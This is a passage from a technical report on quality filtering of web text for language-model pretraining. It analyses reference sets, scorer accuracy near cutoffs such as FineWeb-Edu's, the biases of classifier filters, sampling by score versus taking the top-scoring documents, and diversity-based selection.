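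In the comparison mentioned earlier, filtered web text scored 53.8% and its own reference set scored 50.1%. The researchers needed a reference set big enough to train on, so they trained a scorer on OpenOrca and took the top 20% of the crawl. They then trained a second scorer with that 20% as its positives, kept the top 1%, and compared models trained on each set. The "reference set" is therefore also filtered web text, and the comparison is between a loose filter and a much stricter one. Stricter filtering had already raised accuracy in their other experiments, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. It also doesn't show that filtered web text beats an equally large body of hand-picked writing.

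The 3.7-point gap may also be uncertain. The paper uses ARC-Easy, which has 2,376 test questions, for most of its experiments. If these accuracies are for ARC-Easy too, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, before counting variation between training runs.

### A definition of quality that the scores fail

Nait Saada and colleagues propose another way to say that one dataset is better than another, which they call data-conditioning. A clean dataset is better conditioned than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean data predicts the *dirty* data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data:

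$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{clean}, D_{dirty}) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta_{dirty}, D_{dirty})$$

Here θ is the trained model and 𝓛 is its average loss, and both sides of the comparison use the same number of training examples. With perfect training and ample data, a model trained on the clean set could never do better on messy text than a model trained on that messy text, because the best training data for a distribution comes from the distribution itself. Real training is imperfect, and clean text is sometimes so much easier to learn from that the model trained on it does better even on the messy text.

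The first test used text damaged on purpose by shuffling the words in some share of the documents. Models trained on less damaged text also did better on the more damaged text, with some exceptions at the extremes. So the definition can detect a difference in quality that everyone would accept.

The scores of a classifier trained on OpenOrca did not produce this order. When the researchers divided the crawl into bands by score, the middle bands were better conditioned than the bottom 30%, as expected, but also better than the top 5%, meaning that a model trained on middle-scoring pages predicted the top-scoring pages better than a model trained on those pages did. The researchers suspect that the middle bands are more varied, and they think the score measures style or subject more than quality.

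A score that fails this test can still be useful, but "quality score" is a misleading name for it. The same kind of score raised ARC-Easy accuracy, and a developer who cares about science questions may not mind how well the model predicts the rest of the crawl.

All the models tested were small. Most had 350 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens, and the largest had 1.3 billion parameters. The experiments relied heavily on ARC-Easy because models this small score close to chance on harder tests. Scaling laws fitted to models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters suggest that the results for shuffled text would mostly hold for larger models, though the advantage of clean data narrows with longer training. The derivation of the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on model size, but it assumes an ideal scorer, and the experiments used a logistic regression on document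 embeddings.

### Selecting by effect on chosen tasks

If labels are a doubtful stand-in, a developer can try to estimate a document's effect on the model instead. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, did this before DCLM appeared. They picked some target tasks and looked for the training set that would give the lowest loss on them. Trying every subset is impossible, so they approximated the loss on a target example x as a sum over the documents in the training set S:

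$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_x(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \theta_{x,i}$$

Each θ is the estimated effect of one document on one target example, and a negative value means the document helps. The researchers estimated these effects from the gradients of four models with 125 million parameters, averaged each document's effects over the target examples, and kept the documents with the lowest averages. This method treats a document's effect as the same whatever else is in the set, so the ten-thousandth page on yeast counts as much as the first.

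The study used three target tasks (reading comprehension, trivia, and guessing the last word of a passage) and tested 1.3-billion-parameter models on fifteen other benchmarks. Average accuracy was 38.3% with the study's selection method, 36.3% with randomly chosen documents, and 35.6% with documents chosen by a classifier whose reference set was Wikipedia, books and web pages. Random selection needed about twice the compute to match the accuracy of the study's method.

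Many of the documents they selected look worthless. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension task, their examples include a rambling advertisement for leather sofas that contains a question, and a garbled dictionary entry. The classifier's picks for the same task included a tidy passage on medieval churches. A human annotator would surely have preferred the passage on churches, but the model trained on the odder selection did better on SQuAD. A few samples are weak evidence, but they show that the documents useful for training can be very different from the ones a reader would rate highly.

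Engstrom and colleagues also gave the classifier those same three target tasks as its reference set, and it still did no better than random selection. A year later, Mizrahi and colleagues got good results by choosing documents for their similarity to a task, even though the earlier result seems to count against that approach.

Benchmark-targeted ranking turns benchmark questions and 10 million web pages into vectors. For each question, it ranks all the pages by similarity, and a page's score is its best rank across all the questions. A fastText scorer then learns to predict which pages fall in the top 10% and scores the whole pool. The benchmark average fell from 62.2% to 58.3% when the researchers averaged all the questions into a single vector, and to 58.2% when they favored pages that were fairly similar to many questions. The earlier classifier may have failed because it too treated the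 target tasks as a single group, though the two studies also differ in model size and in how they represent text.

Mizrahi and colleagues then tested ordinary reference sets with the same procedure. The average was 56.0% without a filter, 52.3% with GitHub code, 55.9% with Wikipedia, and 60.2% with DCLM's mix of OpenHermes and ELI5. Wikipedia was again no better than no filter, even with a different scoring method. The best single source, at 60.4%, was a set of school-style mathematics problems, which few people would choose as a model of good web text. StackExchange reached only 56.3% despite its question-and-answer format, so that format alone does not seem to explain the higher scores.

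*MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on language models for phones and other small devices, suggests a way to choose a reference set with less compute. Its hypothesis is that text that improves a model trained directly on it will also make good positive examples for a scorer. This is a reasonable first guess, but KnowledgePile is a counterexample. Fine-tuning on all of it did not improve ARC-Easy accuracy, but filtering the crawl with it did.

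### Does quality then just mean likeness to benchmarks?

A developer might choose documents because they resemble benchmark questions, or choose a reference set because it raised benchmark scores. "Quality" would then mean only similarity to those benchmarks, so better scores on them would be unsurprising.

Results from Mizrahi and colleagues support much of this objection. When they selected data to target a single benchmark, the model usually came first on that benchmark and often did badly on others. The model trained on data selected for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scored 28.7% on MMLU, compared with 53.0% when the data was selected for MMLU. Targeting all ten benchmarks together removed most of this trade-off among the ten, but on 39 other tasks the resulting model averaged 44.2%, below the 46.3% of a model trained on DCLM's selection. That comparison somewhat favours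 DCLM, because Li and colleagues considered results on many of those tasks when they chose its reference set.

The objection doesn't explain the whole gain. In the longest runs, with 1.4 trillion training tokens, the unfiltered pool scored 63.3% on the ten benchmarks. Filtering aimed at those ten raised the score to 66.5%, and filtering aimed only at the 39 other tasks raised it to 65.0%, so about half the improvement came without targeting the test benchmarks. Leaked answers aren't a good explanation either, since removing pages that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average by only 0.2 points. But the 39 tasks are also benchmarks, and many have the same short question-and-answer form, so the results show that gains transfer between tests, not that they transfer to everything people use a model for.

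Successful filters can also select largely different documents. The selection aimed at the 39 tasks and DCLM's selection produced models that performed almost equally well on both groups of tasks, but the two selections shared only 32% of their top documents.

OpenHermes and ELI5 also came first in DCLM's average over all 53 tasks, but the winner can change with other kinds of evaluation. Marin, an open project for training language models, compared five reference sets in *Quality Classifier Comparison*, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the top 20% of a sample of FineWeb. Wikipedia and peS2o, a collection of academic papers, did especially well on the project's internal evaluation. StackExchange came first on bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text, with Wikipedia close behind. These results come from brief notes on an experiment and deserve less weight than the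 larger studies, but Wikipedia was near the top on both measures, which are of a kind that CORE leaves out.

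## Errors near the cutoff: the case of FineWeb-Edu

Even when a label identifies useful text, the small scorer trained to reproduce it makes mistakes, and how much they harm the pretrained model depends on where they fall relative to the cutoff. FineWeb-Edu is a good case to examine because Hugging Face published the scorer, the data the scorer selected and a full count of its errors on held-out pages.

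### How Hugging Face made the dataset

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the judge model, scored each sample page by adding up points, following instructions given in the *FineWeb Datasheet*, a supplement to the FineWeb paper. A page gets one point for basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements, and a second for touching on something relevant to education, even superficially or in a muddled way. The third point requires a coherent page that introduces concepts from the school curriculum. The fourth is for something like a textbook chapter, and the fifth for outstanding teaching material. Hugging Face focused the instructions on primary and grade school to keep the judge from favouring very technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

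According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, the developers used 410,000 of the 460,000 labelled pages for training and held back the other 50,000. (The model card gives 450,000 training pages.) They rounded the scorer's output to whole numbers, so a cutoff of 3 keeps pages with an unrounded score above 2.5, including the baking page, which scored 2.7. This cutoff removed 92% of FineWeb.

### Benchmark results at different cutoffs

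Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an online account of the project, describes how the developers tested cutoffs with 1.82-billion-parameter models trained on 8 billion tokens from a single crawl. A cutoff of 3 gave the best overall results. Stricter cutoffs further raised scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but significantly lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A test on 28 billion tokens compared cutoffs of 2, 3 and 4, and 3 again had the best average score.

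Hugging Face then trained models on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. The FineWeb-Edu model scored much higher on ARC than the FineWeb model, and its MMLU score was 37%, compared with 33%. It reached 33.6% on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the public dataset that came second on this benchmark, needed about 300 billion tokens to reach the same score. But the average over all the benchmarks rose by only about 2%, and the HellaSwag score fell slightly.

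The filtered data also made the model worse at predicting much ordinary web text. Its perplexity on Reddit posts was 29.9, compared with 23.8 for the model trained on FineWeb, and on tweets in African American English it was 575 rather than 247. On arXiv papers its perplexity was lower, at 23.4 compared with 32.3. A more accurate scorer would probably not have prevented the increases in perplexity, because the judge was instructed to reward school material, and even a scorer that copied the judge perfectly would have removed most tweets.

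### No direct test of accuracy

The scorer gave the same whole-number score as the judge on 71% of held-out pages. It did worse against labels from a different judge, with a ROC-AUC of 0.66 in Reflection AI's tests. Despite this modest accuracy, it produced a much better training set, at least for knowledge and reasoning.

*The FineWeb Datasets* doesn't show whether a more accurate scorer would have produced an even better model, because it reports models trained on data from one scorer at several cutoffs and doesn't compare scorers of different accuracy. The developers also tried two Mixtral models as judges, and a jury of those two and Llama 3, but they report only that Llama 3 alone gave the most reliable results.

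Hugging Face's *FinePDFs*, a later project on text from PDF files, did train models on data from several scorers. The developers wrote four sets of instructions, had a judge label about 300,000 samples with each, and trained a small scorer on each set of labels. The original educational instructions gave the best results. A revised version that rewarded expert-level material gave nearly the same results as no filtering, and did worse at stricter cutoffs. But each scorer was trained on different labels, so we can infer little from the differences between the models about how accurately each scorer reproduced its labels.

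*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares scorers built on two embedding networks, each with labels in the style of FineWeb-Edu and of DCLM, by training one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The choice of network and the choice of labels each made only a modest difference to benchmark results. The network comparison is evidence about the effect of scorer accuracy only to the extent that scorers built on the two networks differ in accuracy.

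### Which errors cross the cutoff

Hugging Face's model card includes a confusion matrix for 46,867 held-out pages, which shows how many pages with each label received each score from the scorer.

| Judge's label | Scored 0 | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Scored 4 | Scored 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2,791 | 2,858 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 919 | 22,343 | 3,180 | 69 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3,225 | 6,330 | 757 | 7 | 0 |
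| 3 | 1 | 66 | 1,473 | 1,694 | 173 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 98 | 420 | 283 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 85 | 21 | 1 |

The model card lists precision and recall for each of the six scores but not for the decision to keep a page, so the figures for that decision were calculated from the confusion matrix. At a cutoff of 3, the scorer keeps 3,513 pages. The judge labeled 2,679 of these 3 or higher, so precision is 76%. The judge gave 4,339 pages in the whole sample a label of 3 or higher, so recall is 62%. F1 for the pages worth keeping is 0.68.

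Hugging Face reports an F1 of 0.82 at this cutoff. This is probably an average over both classes, because the F1 is 0.68 for pages to keep and 0.97 for pages to reject, and the average of those is 0.83.

The scorer disagrees with the judge on 13,425 pages, but only 2,494 of these errors, or 19%, move a page across the cutoff. The other 10,931 leave the page on the correct side. In most of those, the scorer confuses a 0 with a 1 or a 1 with a 2, and the filter removes the page either way.

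A scorer that corrected all 10,931 errors that stay on one side of the cutoff, and left the rest unchanged, would raise six-way accuracy from 71% to 95%. But it would keep the same pages, so the model trained on them would be the same apart from random variation between runs. A second scorer that corrected only the 2,494 errors that cross the cutoff would reach 77% accuracy, but it would keep every page that the judge scored at or above the cutoff and no others. A developer who chose between the two by six-way accuracy would pick the first.

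The same matrix shows why these measures are a poor guide to the cutoff itself. The figures below are again arithmetic.

| Cutoff | Share of pages kept | Accuracy of the decision | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 31.3% | 85.9% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 94.7% | 76.3% | 61.7% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98.3% | 62.9% | 32.9% | 0.43 |

Accuracy is highest at a cutoff of 4, mainly because the classifier then correctly rejects almost every page. F1 is highest at 2, but the trained models did best at 3.

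### Why swapping a 2 for a 3 costs little

Of the 2,494 errors that put a page on the wrong side of the cutoff, 2,230 (89%) confuse a 2 with a 3. The scorer accepts 757 pages labelled 2 and rejects 1,473 labelled 3. Such pages are often hard to tell apart. Under the judge's instructions, a slightly disorganised page on volcanoes might earn a 2 and a coherent but incomplete one a 3, but the judge could easily have decided otherwise. Hugging Face attributes the scorer's errors mostly to noise in the judge's labels.

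Suppose that a page's usefulness for training rises smoothly with its label. Call the usefulness of a page with label t v(t), and the cutoff c. If the scorer keeps a page with a label slightly below c in place of one right at the cutoff, the loss is

$$v(c) - v(t) \approx v'(c)\,(c-t)$$

The loss gets smaller as t gets closer to c. Keeping a casino advertisement instead of a borderline page could do harm, but two borderline pages are nearly interchangeable. This assumes that usefulness doesn't change sharply at the cutoff, and that the swapped pages aren't all of one kind, such as all on a single topic.

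The scorer's errors lower the average label of the pages it keeps from 3.24, which a perfect scorer with the same cutoff would reach, to 3.00. The average for the whole sample is 1.31, so the scorer achieves about 88% of the increase that a perfect one would (calculated from the matrix). Of the 3,513 pages it keeps, only 70 have a label of 1, and none has a label of 0.

Labels reflect the judge's criteria, so this average can't show how useful a page that scores 2 is for training a model. Hugging Face also released a dataset with a cutoff of 2, because that cutoff gave strong results too. It has about four times as many tokens as FineWeb-Edu, so about three-quarters of its text scored a 2. If a dataset made mostly of 2s works well, then a kept set in which about a fifth of the pages should have scored 2 is unlikely to be much worse because of them.

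Two scorers can match the judge equally often but differ in how far off their misses are. FineWeb-Edu's scorer is within one point of the judge on 99% of pages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish language model, describes a scorer with a similar scale and nearly the same rate of exact matches, 70.7%, but only 93.9% of its scores are within one point. It therefore makes errors of two points or more about seven times as often. Errors that large are far more likely than one-point errors to keep an advertisement or discard a good lesson.

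### A second scorer with nearly the same accuracy

In *FineWeb-Edu FastText classifier*, the independent developer kenhktsui tried to reproduce the judge's scores with fastText, which can process more than 2,000 pages per second on a CPU. The classifier's six-way accuracy is 68%, less than four points below that of Hugging Face's scorer. Despite this small gap, the two differ a lot at the cutoff. Every figure in the comparison except six-way accuracy is calculated from the two confusion matrices.

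| At a cutoff of 3 | Hugging Face's scorer | fastText version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six-way accuracy | 71% | 68% |
| Pages kept, out of 46,867 | 3,513 | 2,344 |
| Precision | 76% | 72% |
| Recall | 62% | 40% |
| F1 for pages to keep | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Recall for pages labelled 4 or 5 | 87% | 69% |
| Average label of kept pages | 3.00 | 2.91 |

The fastText version misses 60% of the pages that the judge would have kept. Six-way accuracy barely reflects this because 57% of the sample is pages labelled 1, and fastText scores slightly more of those correctly than Hugging Face's scorer does (87% against 84%). This offsets much of its weakness on the pages labelled 3, of which it scores only a third correctly.

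The two test samples contain different pages, so small differences in results mean little. For example, the fastText sample has only two pages labeled 5, and Hugging Face's has 125. But both samples have over 4,000 pages labeled 3 or higher, and the 22-point gap in recall is about twenty times its standard error.

The two scorers also differ on which pages they rank highest. On more than a million documents from another collection, kenhktsui found a rank correlation of about 0.59 between their scores. If the scores were jointly normal with that correlation, the top 7.5% of each ranking would have only a little over a third of their pages in common (calculated for this report). Real scores aren't normally distributed, particularly after rounding, so the true overlap could be quite different.

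A model trained on the pages fastText keeps would not necessarily be worse. Those pages have nearly the same average label as those the other scorer keeps, so fastText's main fault at this cutoff is that it keeps too few. A developer could turn its class probabilities into a finer score and lower the cutoff until it kept 7.5% of pages, though precision would probably fall. If the training run needed only a few hundred billion tokens from a pool of 15 trillion, even the smaller set would be enough. There seems to be no published comparison of models trained on the pages these two scorers keep.

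### Better measures for a hard filter

A hard filter only keeps or removes pages, so scoring errors that stay on one side of the cutoff don't affect it. Precision within the kept share is therefore a better measure than six-way accuracy, ROC-AUC or rank correlation. If a developer plans to keep 8% of the crawl, they can take each scorer's top 8% and check what proportion has the desired label. Using the same share for every scorer prevents one from looking more precise because it keeps fewer pages. Labelling pages from the kept set instead of the whole crawl also reduces the standard error. For FineWeb-Edu's scorer, 1,000 labelled pages from the kept set would give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for precision, compared with about 5 points for 1,000 random pages from the crawl (arithmetic).

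Precision still counts a wrongly kept page the same whether its label is 2 or 0. If all 834 pages that FineWeb-Edu's scorer wrongly keeps had a label of 0, its precision would remain 76%, but the average label of the kept pages would drop from 3.00 to 2.55. Reporting that average, or the number of kept pages with each label, would show the difference.

Recall matters less when the developer has more text to spare. kenhktsui sees the fastText version's tendency to score pages too low as an advantage, since there is plenty of web text. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which describes a filter for single lines of text, favors leaving in some bad lines over deleting good ones. Both can be right, because a developer who keeps 8% of a huge crawl can usually replace a good page that the filter missed, whereas deleting a line may leave a gap in a page the developer wants to keep.

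The F-beta score lets developers state this preference as a number. With precision P and recall R, it is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

A β of 1 gives the ordinary F1, and smaller values put more weight on precision. In *FinePDFs*, Hugging Face set β to 0.1 when choosing cutoffs for a classifier that identifies a document's language, and required a precision of at least 90%. With that β, FineWeb-Edu's scorer gets 0.76 and the fastText version 0.71, a much smaller gap than in F1 (our calculation). The gap a developer should care about depends on whether the filter keeps enough documents for the planned run.

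Developers can also train a scorer directly on keep-or-discard decisions. In *MoganBert-TR*, a fastText model trained on grades from 0 to 5 reached only about 54% accuracy. The developers then used their slower, more accurate scorer to make about 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions and trained a new fastText model on them. The new model agreed with the slower scorer on 94.4% of pages in a new batch. The two figures aren't comparable, because two options are easier to guess than six and the labels came from different sources. If nearly all the pages were in one class, a model could also score about that high by always choosing that class. The approach still makes sense for a hard filter, because the new model doesn't have to learn distinctions between grades on the same side of the cutoff.

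Errors above the cutoff matter if the developer weights some kept pages more than others. Reflection AI divides web text into twenty tiers by score, drops the lowest eleven and repeats the better remaining tiers more often during training. Scoring a page 5 instead of 3 would change nothing in FineWeb-Edu, but under such a scheme, training would repeat the page too often.

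## Random errors and errors that fall on one kind of document

The effect of errors that put documents on the wrong side of the cutoff also depends on whether those errors fall mostly on one kind of document, such as the chatty science pages in the first section's example.

### How errors change the kept set

Let p(x) be the share of the pool that consists of documents of kind x, and k(x) the chance that the scorer keeps such a document. In the kept set, the share of kind x is

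$$p_{kept}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,k(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,k(x')}$$

Suppose that errors depend only on whether a document is good or bad. The scorer then keeps every kind of good document with the same probability r and every kind of bad document with probability f. Among the good documents, r multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

$$p_{kept}(x \mid good) = p(x \mid good)$$

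When a scorer's errors are random, filtering changes only the proportion of good to bad documents. If good documents are a share π of the pool, and the filter keeps a fraction r of them and a fraction f of the bad ones, then good documents make up πr / (πr + (1 − π)f) of the kept set. A higher f raises the share of bad text in the kept set, and a lower r means that the developer needs a larger crawl to fill the same training run.

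If r varies with topic, format or dialect, it no longer cancels. Each kind of good document then gains or loses share according to its own r.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pages in a pool are good, 500 on physics and 500 on car repair. Scorer A keeps 60% of the good pages on each topic. Scorer B keeps 95% of the good physics pages and 45% of the good car repair pages, perhaps because its labels came from textbooks. Each scorer also keeps 180 of the 9,000 bad pages.

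| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good physics pages kept | 300 | 475 |
| Good car repair pages kept | 300 | 225 |
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Precision | 77% | 80% |
| Recall | 60% | 70% |
| Split of good pages, physics to car repair | 50 to 50 | 68 to 32 |

B agrees better with the labels on every measure, but which scorer gives the better model depends on whether good text or training time is scarce. Suppose a model's error on a topic falls as n^(−0.3), where n is the number of good pages on that topic in its training data, and bad pages have no effect. If the developer trains on everything each scorer keeps, the model trained on B's pages has about 2% lower average error over the two topics, because B found more good pages. If the run has room for only a fixed number of pages, fewer than either scorer keeps, the model trained on A's pages has about 2% lower average error,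 because B's extra physics pages take up space that car repair pages would have filled. Each scorer keeps its advantage if 0.3 is replaced by any value between 0 and 1.

A benchmark that asked only physics questions would favour B in both cases, and the developer would never notice the loss.

### What random errors cost

An experiment with deliberately added junk gives some idea of how dilution affects a model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and mixed in either random letter strings or extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds of junk made a model with 15 million parameters worse, but the harm shrank as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, most of the mixtures with shuffled pages gave better models than the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The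 exception was the mixture with eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, and that model was still improving when training ended.

Random strings are a purer test of dilution than shuffled pages, which still carry some information because words like "France" and "Paris" appear together. With random strings, too, the gap closed as the models grew. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process junk separately from useful text. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage of adding shuffled pages disappeared on the first token of a document, where no earlier text shows whether the page is shuffled.

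These models made many passes over a small sample, and junk did make them worse when there was less training. More broadly, the paper finds that, with enough compute, training on unfiltered Common Crawl produces better models than training on the output of five standard filters, including DCLM's. But for DCLM's full pool, it estimates that skipping the filter would produce a better model only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times its estimate for the largest current training runs. With ordinary amounts of compute, a random false positive therefore still wastes training time, even if it does little lasting damage.

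False statements in otherwise normal text are more dangerous than junk, because a model can't easily separate them from true ones. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the false claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it appears on enough pages. They found few pages with false claims like this in Common Crawl. For MMLU's astronomy questions, for example, a judge model found about fourteen times as many pages supporting the correct answers as contradicting them.

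### Whose writing scores well

Early evidence of systematic preferences comes from the filter for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that filter from OpenAI's description. Their reference set combined Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The scorer was 91.7% accurate on held-out text, and they used it to score 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers.

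Topic had a large effect on the score. Compared with pieces about food, opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

Schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas also got higher scores, but these effects were much smaller. Scores were one point higher where local home values were twice as high, and the school and neighbourhood variables together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The analysis didn't control for topic, so some of the difference may come from what students at different schools write about.

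The scorer also measured writing quality poorly. Across 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Answers to the baseline question scored 67 points lower than answers about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. The scores also did not distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones.

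Gururangan and colleagues trained no language models on the filtered text, so their study shows which writing such a filter would remove but not how removing it affects a model. It also shows that an accuracy of 91.7% reveals little about the errors, since a preference for election coverage probably helps a scorer recognise the reference set.

### When stricter filtering makes the model worse

A year earlier, Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, had trained models on text from a similar filter, a fastText scorer with Reddit-linked web pages as its reference set. He filtered Common Crawl at six levels of strictness, discarding between 41% and 93% of documents. Each kept set was 40 gigabytes, so stricter filters drew on more raw text. He trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 13 tasks.

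Average accuracy rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. The best strictness varied by task, and several tasks were too noisy to show any trend. On almost every task, the strictest filter did not give the best model.

Gao explains the fall by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A page's score reflects partly its quality and partly a superficial resemblance to the reference set. The stricter the cutoff, the more the kept pages owe their scores to that resemblance. In a simple version, the score is S = Q + E, where Q is quality and E is an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of a page with score s is then

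$$E[Q \mid S=s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,s$$

With these assumptions, average quality still rises with the cutoff, but more slowly than the score. The simple version therefore explains diminishing returns but not the drop in accuracy that Gao observed. A drop could occur if extreme errors were much more common than in a normal distribution, or if removing the kinds of text that the scorer ranks low made the model worse.

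Gao found some evidence that the filter removed such text. He trained a second classifier to tell books from Reddit-linked pages and applied it to the documents kept at each filter setting. The share of book-like text stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. Accuracy at predicting the last word of passages from novels, measured by the LAMBADA benchmark, also fell, though only at stricter settings. The share of text resembling medical abstracts fell too, shortly before accuracy on a set of medical questions did.

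This evidence is weaker than it looks. The second classifier learned to label a page book-like when it differed from the Reddit-linked pages, and the filter selected pages that resembled them. We would therefore expect the measured share to fall somewhat even if the filter had removed no useful fiction. Gao also changed the filter's strictness and the mixture of text together, so we can't tell from his experiment which of them lowered accuracy.

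### Sampling by score instead of taking the top

One can test the effect of a narrower selection by keeping the scores fixed and changing only how strictly they determine which documents enter the training set. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) did this in *QuRating* for four criteria: educational value, facts and trivia, required expertise, and writing style. They had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on each criterion, then trained a scorer so that the difference between two texts' scores predicts which one GPT-3.5 prefers. The scorer matched over 93% of held-out judgments.

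Their first method took the highest-scoring documents. The second drew documents at random, with probability proportional to

$$\exp(s/\tau)$$

where s is the score, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and τ sets how evenly the draws spread. At τ = 2, a document one standard deviation above the mean is about 1.65 times as likely as an average one to come up in a given draw, so low-scoring text still has a chance. Both methods chose 30 billion tokens from 260 billion and kept the original proportions of sources such as books and code. Wettig and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection.

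| Criterion | Accuracy, top documents | Accuracy, sampled | Perplexity, top documents | Perplexity, sampled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 | 10.59 | 8.91 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 | 10.56 | 8.91 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 | 11.54 | 8.93 |
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 | 10.53 | 8.90 |

A model's accuracy is its average over ten tasks. The model trained on randomly chosen documents had an accuracy of 44.9 and a perplexity of 8.96. The same scores for required expertise produced a model that was worse or better than this one, depending on how the developers used them. The scorer's held-out accuracy was the same in both cases.

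For educational value, the two methods have equal averages but different strengths. Taking the top documents gave better results than sampling on reading comprehension (54.7 against 53.3) but worse results on common sense (54.9 against 56.3) and world knowledge (14.4 against 15.7). A developer who tested only reading comprehension would choose the narrower set of top documents. Sampling also lowered the average score of the chosen documents, which would normally be a disadvantage, so its gains are fairly good evidence that variety itself helps.

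Wettig and colleagues also checked which kinds of web page their scorer gives higher scores to, using pages where people or businesses describe themselves. When they sampled 10% of these pages by educational value, they kept 16% of those about research and universities but only 6% of those about women's fashion. The differences were much larger when they took the top-scoring 10%.

Unequal rates like these may be correct, because fashion pages may have less educational value. A developer needs labels within each topic to tell a biased scorer from one that faithfully reproduces its labels. Wettig and colleagues found one apparent systematic error, where some documents scored well because they were about schools or universities, even though they taught nothing.

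### What DCLM's scorer does to code

More recent evidence concerns the fastText scorer that DCLM's developers released. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, compared it with a method that ignores quality and selects for variety. That method turns documents into vectors and repeatedly adds those with the highest leverage score:

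$$\ell(z) = \sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}$$

Here zᵢ measures how far a candidate document points in direction i, σᵢ² measures how common that direction already is in the selected set, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A document gets a high score if it points in directions that the set lacks. If the set is full of cake recipes, for example, another recipe adds little, but a page on Python would score well.

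They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens from each selection of web text.

| Web text | Average accuracy on language tasks | Bits per byte on code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top 40% by DCLM's scorer | 50.2 | 2.67 |
| 40% chosen for variety | 48.9 | 2.56 |
| Random | 47.7 | 2.73 |

DCLM's scorer produced the model with the best (lowest) bits per byte on language tasks, but the varied selection produced the best model on code. The ranking on code stayed the same when dedicated programming data made up 30% of the training text.

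The model trained on the scorer's selection predicted code better than the one trained on random text. Ma and colleagues conclude that the scorer removes too much code, and they may be right. But if it had removed most of the useful code, the model would probably have predicted code worse than the one trained on random text, unless better prose also helps a model predict code. The results show that a more varied selection is better for code, but they don't show that the scorer makes a model worse at it.

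### When a weaker model selects data as well

*Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) studies a related problem in which a better model doesn't always choose better data. A developer has many unlabelled examples but can label only some of them. A surrogate model, trained on other labelled data, predicts the labels, and the developer uses those predictions to choose which examples to label. The developer then trains a final model on the chosen examples and their true labels.

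In one image-classification experiment, a strong surrogate was trained on 14,720 labelled images and a weak one on 1,472. The final model's error was about the same whichever surrogate selected its training data. The paper reports that in certain other cases the less accurate surrogate selected better data.

This finding is experimental, and the paper's theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem covers the case where the true label probabilities lie within some range around the surrogate's predictions. To minimise the worst-case error, a developer should then choose data as though the labels followed the least favourable probabilities in that range. A developer who instead treats an imperfect surrogate's predictions as exact can choose badly.

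For example, a developer might want to estimate how often the label is "yes" in each of two equally large groups of examples. If the true rate in a group is θ and n of its examples have labels, the squared error of the estimate is about θ(1 − θ)/n. To minimise the total error, the developer should divide the labels in proportion to √(θ(1 − θ)). If the surrogate predicts rates of 1% and 40%, the first group gets 17% of the labels. If the true rates could be up to ten points higher, the worst case is 11% and 50%, and the first group should get 38%.

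Accounting for uncertainty in the surrogate spreads the selection more evenly. A weak surrogate often makes less extreme predictions, so it may have a similar effect by accident. That would explain how it can match or beat a stronger surrogate, though the theorem doesn't prove this.

The analogy with pretraining is loose. Kolossov and colleagues use the surrogate to find informative examples, often those it predicts with low confidence, whereas a quality scorer selects documents that resemble good ones. Their selection can't depend on the true labels, but a document scorer is given the tokens that the language model will learn to predict. Their mathematical results are also for much simpler models and assume that the pool and the test data come from the same distribution, which is seldom true of a web crawl and a benchmark.

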